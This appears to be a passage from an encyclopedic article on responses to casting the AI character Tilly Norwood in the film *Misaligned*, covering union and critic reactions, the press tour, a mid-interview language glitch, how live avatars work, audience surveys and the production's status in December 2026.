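Much of this depends on the ending. The heroine of a coming-of-age story usually comes to terms with what troubles her, and if Tilly only learns to forgive herself, the film will have reduced the performers' complaint to a stage of her growing up. An ending in which she tried to find and pay the people she was built from would be a stronger criticism of the film's makers. It is also uncertain whether the film will have the promised depth. Brodesser-Akner, who spent longer with the character than most journalists, described the experience as "trying to dig to the depths of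 something and not finding any", in a passage that Landymore quotes. But she was writing about the character, and a good script could give the heroine more depth than a chatbot showed in an interview.

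## Responses to the casting, July to December 2026

Reports on *Misaligned* in July 2026 quoted a condemnation of Tilly Norwood that the union SAG-AFTRA had written nine months earlier, before Particle6 announced the film. Neither SAG-AFTRA nor Equity is known to have issued a statement about the film. ACTRA's best-known comments on the character also date from 2025.

### Old statements in new stories

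Some outlets made clear that the quotation was old. WDEF, which carried a CBS story, reported that SAG-AFTRA had spoken "in September". Pierrepont quoted the union without a date. The New York Sun put the sentence about audiences not being interested directly under its headline and introduced it with "the actors union says". *AI actress Tilly Norwood has created a Hollywood firestorm*, which Northeastern Global News published before the film was announced, contains the same sentence.

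The union qualified its claim about audiences with "from what we've seen" in September 2025, when the public had seen very little of the character. A reader who saw the sentence in July 2026 could easily take it as a judgment of everything since, including "Take the Lead". A new statement might also have said whether the union thinks an AI heroine would pass the "significant additional value" test in its 2026 contract, which came after the old statement.

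On the day of the announcement, ABC News asked for comment from SAG-AFTRA and Actors' Equity, the American stage union, which is separate from Britain's Equity. The unions may have seen little to gain from answering, though this is only a guess. The film was at an early stage, Particle6 wasn't known to have signed the unions' contracts, and the 2025 dispute had multiplied the character's followers within days. Britain's Equity was also busy with its talks with Pact, and the AI protections that Creamer reported in November were for British film and television generally.

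A union did respond in Norway. The leader of the Norwegian actors' union, Norsk Skuespillerforbund, said that the character "does not qualify for membership with us", as Godal (2026), in *KI-skapt skuespiller genererer debatt*, reported in the newspaper *Klassekampen* on 17 July. Nobody is known to have applied on the character's behalf, so the remark mostly restates SAG-AFTRA's point that Tilly Norwood isn't an actor. Godal also pointed out that the character had got its first film role from the company that created it, a detail that many headlines about the casting left out. (The article calls Particle6 Dutch, probably because van der Velden is.)

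Several of the actors' remarks in the July stories were also from 2025. Pierrepont placed comments by Emily Blunt, Natasha Lyonne and Melissa Barrera about talent agencies alongside new interviews with filmmakers. Those three actors may well dislike the film, but their comments were not objections to it.

### Critics and filmmakers

The Canadian film critic Richard Crouse raised a new objection, telling Vennavally-Rao that he hated the idea of giving a non-human actor "a role that could have been played by a human". This objection applies regardless of the film's quality or whether anyone's face was copied. It is weaker if van der Velden or another actor performs the lead through performance capture, because a human would then be playing the role, though without showing her own face.

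Crouse, who suspected a publicity stunt, also said that the character had "virtually no social media interaction" because it isn't real, and that younger viewers care about authenticity. His claim about social media is hard to reconcile with the character's large Instagram following, unless he meant that few of the followers were fans.

Two independent filmmakers gave Pierrepont more specific reasons for doubt. Jeff Most, a producer of *The Crow*, argued that "screen acting lives in the eyes", where viewers read a character's thoughts. Crouse similarly said that AI characters' eyes "don't look real". Performance capture partly addresses this objection, because the person being filmed is thinking about the scene. But software can easily lose a glance that lasts a few frames when it redraws it on another face.

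Matthew Nevin, a producer and director, worried about "consent, transparency, ethics and audience trust". Particle6 has a reasonable answer on transparency, because it advertises that its star is AI and ticket buyers are unlikely to feel tricked, but it has no comparable answer on consent. Nevin accepts AI as a production tool, and Most sees a use for it in visual effects and in cutting costs, but both men, much like the unions, oppose using it to replace performers.

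Reaction on social media was blunter. Hotpress' *AI actor Tilly Norwood will debut in feature film Misaligned* (2026) reported a "widespread industry backlash" and quoted two posts. The writer and director Spyder Dobrofsky wrote that nobody "in the entire world" wanted to see the film. Luke Barnett, an actor and filmmaker, wrote that the industry "isn't hiring Tilly Norwood" and told his followers not to let the headlines scare them.

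Barnett appears to have been right about that, since the only known employer is the owner. His other claim, that "this is all a scam", is stronger than the evidence supports, especially now that Particle6 has hired a drama producer.

### Who welcomed it

Van der Velden told Page Six, the New York Post's gossip column, that the response was "overwhelmingly positive" and that directors "want to work with Tilly". The interview is undated, but she probably gave it before the film was announced, because she also said she was "fully aligned with SAG" over "these negotiations", and SAG-AFTRA's talks with the studios ended on 2 May. Film-News.co.uk printed her remarks about the response in July, in *AI 'actor' Tilly Norwood to make feature film debut in Misaligned*, where they can look like a description of how people responded to the casting.

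She named no directors. The anonymous director who made test scenes in London supports her claim that at least one was interested, but that director also feared becoming a pariah, which doesn't suggest that the industry was overwhelmingly positive.

Van der Velden told Page Six that she wasn't happy that AI had been trained on her own material either, and that she would "never" get a cheque for it. She has decided to "take the positive in that" and make new things. An actor with no studio of her own might find this harder. Van der Velden also said that she had gone to the police about death threats, and that it was odd for people to say there is no humanity behind the character and "then go after the human behind it".

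By December some established people had chosen to work with the studio. Rob Minkoff, who co-directed *The Lion King*, is attached to develop a Particle6 project called *Storm Dogs*, according to *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer* (Creamer, 2026). His involvement isn't an endorsement of Tilly Norwood, and he has no announced connection with *Misaligned*.

### A press tour before the film

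Particle6 started a press tour in September, before the film was finished. Studios normally send actors on press tours when a film is about to open. The official Tilly Norwood website put the words "Tilly's press tour" above a button for talking to the character. The biography on the same page listed "a feature film" among the things that had kept the character busy, but further down, the page described the film as "in development".

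The studio did have a new conversational version of the character to show, which *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Starts Speaking Cantonese Mid-Interview* (Alston, 2026) identifies as "Talking Tilly". *Tilly Norwood finds her voice* (Priestley, 2026) describes the launch as a "live global experiment" starting on 16 September, in which the public could talk to the character while Particle6 watched how they used it. The company said the character spoke about 30 languages and remembered earlier conversations. Jeremiah Krage, a puppeteer and creature performer who once played Tinky Winky in *Teletubbies*, had helped develop its personality, conversational style and tone of voice.

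Journalists from outlets including CNN and CBS News got their own sessions. Eastern Eye's *Tilly Norwood Makes Journalist Answer Her Questions* (2026) covered a virtual press junket at which the character began interviewing the reporter. Chatbots commonly do this, as developers often design them to keep a conversation going. Darth Sahara's *ИИ-актриса Тилли Норвуд провалила интервью* ("AI actress Tilly Norwood flunked an interview", 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, described an unmoderated conversation that soon became a run of evasive answers, made-up compliments and chatbot errors.

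Particle6 may have valued the tour more as a demonstration of the chatbot than as promotion for the film. According to Alston, the studio said that conferences and other events had already booked Talking Tilly. The studio can sell those appearances even if *Misaligned* is never shown in cinemas.

### How a live avatar works

A talking avatar usually consists of several programs that run in sequence, each using the output of the one before. Particle6 may have changed some of its suppliers between the London interviews and the September version, but the general method is standard.

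1. **Listening.** A speech recognition program turns the sound from the microphone into text. Another program, or another part of the same one, decides when the speaker has finished. It may wait for a silence of a certain length, or judge from the words whether the sentence sounds complete.
2. **Writing.** A language model receives the text, a description of the character and a record of the conversation so far, then writes a reply a few letters or a word at a time. The model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself. The surrounding software has to save them, or notes on them, and add them to the model's instructions.
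3. **Speaking.** A voice generator turns the reply into sound. To save time, it normally starts on the opening words while the language model is still writing the rest.
4. **Moving.** A video model draws the face to fit the sound, with the lips, jaw, blinks and small head movements. At 25 frames a second, it has an average of 40 milliseconds for each frame.

Replying quickly is the hard part for an avatar. Tanya Stivers and colleagues found in a 2009 study of ten languages that people typically begin their answer about a fifth of a second after a question ends. An avatar that waits half a second to make sure the speaker has finished will reply later than a person typically would, but one that waits less will interrupt people who pause for thought. Having two interviewers on a video link makes this harder, because the software must also work out who is talking to whom.

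None of these limits applies to film footage. A team can spend a day on four seconds of video, throw away nineteen versions and keep the twentieth. The script is fixed, and a person can perform the part. An interview, whether bad or charming, is therefore weak evidence of how good *Misaligned* will be.

### The Piers Morgan interview

The best-known stop on the tour was *Piers Morgan Uncensored* on 18 September, where Morgan and the actor Tom Conti questioned the character. The fullest account is AV Club's *Tilly Norwood glitches out on Piers Morgan Uncensored*.

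Conti asked whether the other actors in the film were real or like Tilly Norwood. After a long silence, he asked again. The character replied that *Misaligned* was a hybrid production in which real writers, directors and editors were "still very much involved". Conti said the character hadn't understood the question. It then said the other actors were "all digital twins, just like me", started to explain what a hybrid production was, and switched to Chinese mid-sentence. Conti laughed. When Morgan asked why it had switched, it answered that "sometimes my wires get a bit crossed".

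Bryant (2026), in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Stuns Piers Morgan After Glitching Mid-Interview*, called the Chinese incoherent. Alston identified it as Cantonese.

Nobody has confirmed a technical cause. Van der Velden told Deadline, "I'm guessing she just wanted to show her language skills", and added that the character was "autonomous, after all". She was most likely joking. Alston's headline reported this as "Creator Says It Was Intentional", but her guess about the chatbot's motives wasn't an admission that anybody planned the switch. The character's explanation is no more reliable than its other remarks about itself.

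Speech recognition often causes language errors, because a multilingual recogniser may mistake noise or an accent for another language and so prompt a reply in that language. But this reply began in English and answered Conti's question, so the recogniser had probably worked correctly up to then. It could still have caused the switch in language if it picked up a stray sound partway through the reply and the system started a new one.

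The language model is a more likely cause. Models trained on many languages sometimes switch languages mid-answer. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that an early version of its R1 model mixed languages while reasoning, and that it added a reward in training to discourage this. A model told that its character speaks 30 languages may do this more often than one told to use only English.

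The voice generator could also be the cause, because such programs occasionally drift into another accent or into nonsense that sounds like speech. Bryant's word "incoherently" would fit that. If a Cantonese speaker found that the sentence continued the explanation of hybrid production, the language model almost certainly wrote it. If the sounds meant nothing, the voice generator would be the most likely cause. Particle6 could settle the question by publishing the language model's text.

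The silence and the first, irrelevant answer probably had separate causes. The silence may have occurred because the system did not detect that Conti had finished, or because the connection was slow. The irrelevant answer sounds like the July press release, which also listed directors, writers and editors, so the studio may have put material from the release into the character's instructions. A model given a prepared line on a subject will often use it to answer a loosely related question.

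Morgan's show posted the clip of the failure as an exclusive and told viewers to watch the full interview at 7pm. The interview got more attention than the ones that went smoothly, which helped the programme and perhaps Particle6 too.

### Are audiences interested?

SAG-AFTRA's claim about audiences is partly a prediction about what people will watch, but surveys mostly record what people say. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 76 percent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people. These answers show that people strongly want to know what was made by AI, but not that they would refuse to watch it, and Pew didn't ask about films.

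Music gives a better idea of how people respond to AI-generated work when they encounter it. The streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025, and 97 percent failed a listening test that asked them to identify AI-generated songs among human ones. About two thirds of the streaming users said they would try a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, but 45 percent wanted a way to filter such music out. In the summer of 2025, the Velvet Sundown drew about a million plays on Spotify before most listeners knew that the band's music was AI-generated.

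These results count against the broad claim that people won't listen to or watch computer-generated work. They are weaker evidence that audiences will accept *Misaligned*, because the Velvet Sundown did well while listeners could still believe it was a human band. Everyone who buys a ticket to *Misaligned* will know its lead is AI-generated, since that is the main thing the studio advertises. A three-minute song that can play in the background also takes less time and attention than a feature film.

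Coca-Cola's 2024 AI remake of its familiar Christmas commercial is a closer comparison to film. People online mocked it, but the research company System1 reported that its panel of ordinary viewers gave the commercial the top score. The angriest commenters evidently weren't typical viewers. However, the panel was judging a short, much-loved advertisement, and few of them were likely watching for the acting.

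Crouse said there was "not a great reaction so far" at festivals to a handful of AI-generated films, which he didn't name. He also observed that two of the summer's biggest hits, *Obsession* and *Backrooms*, used practical effects and no AI. Their success shows that people will pay for films made without AI, but testing whether they avoid AI films would require comparing films of similar genre, budget and publicity, and few AI features have had a normal cinema release. Crouse conceded that it remains to be seen whether the public will embrace "an entire movie made with AI".

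Many people know the character's name, so curiosity would probably bring *Misaligned* some viewers. The Deezer survey suggests that many of them would try it once. Keeping them for 90 minutes and getting them to recommend it to friends is harder, and no survey of attitudes to AI can predict whether a particular film will manage that.

### Where the film stood in December 2026

On 1 December Creamer reported that Particle6 had appointed Laura Hafes as its first scripted producer, to lead development of its hybrid film projects. Hafes has worked on *The Crown* and *The Great*, and directed the second unit (the smaller crew that shoots supplementary footage) on *Dope Girls* and *The Power*. Her appointment is the most concrete progress since the July announcement.

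| Part of the production | Publicly known by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stage | In development |
| Lead | Tilly Norwood |
| Producer | Particle6, with Hafes leading development of its hybrid films |
| Director and writer | No names announced |
| Other cast | No names announced |
| Finance and budget | No backer or figure announced |
| Filming or generation of scenes | No start date announced |
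| Distributor and release date | None announced |

The missing director is now the most serious gap, because Hafes is also designing working methods meant to "keep directors in creative control", and a director would normally want a say in them. Particle6 seems to have enough staff to carry on. Van der Velden said the team had grown six-fold in just over a year, and the studio was still recruiting creative producers, AI filmmakers and account managers. Some of them will presumably work for its advertising clients.

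Hafes also gave a different impression of the cast from the one Conti got. She said that AI may enhance the worlds in hybrid films, but that "real actors, directors and the crews behind them" bring those worlds to life. She was speaking about the studio's work in general, so this doesn't guarantee anyone a part in *Misaligned*. But as a producer who will help make the film, she is a better source on its casting than a chatbot that mixed up languages a moment later.
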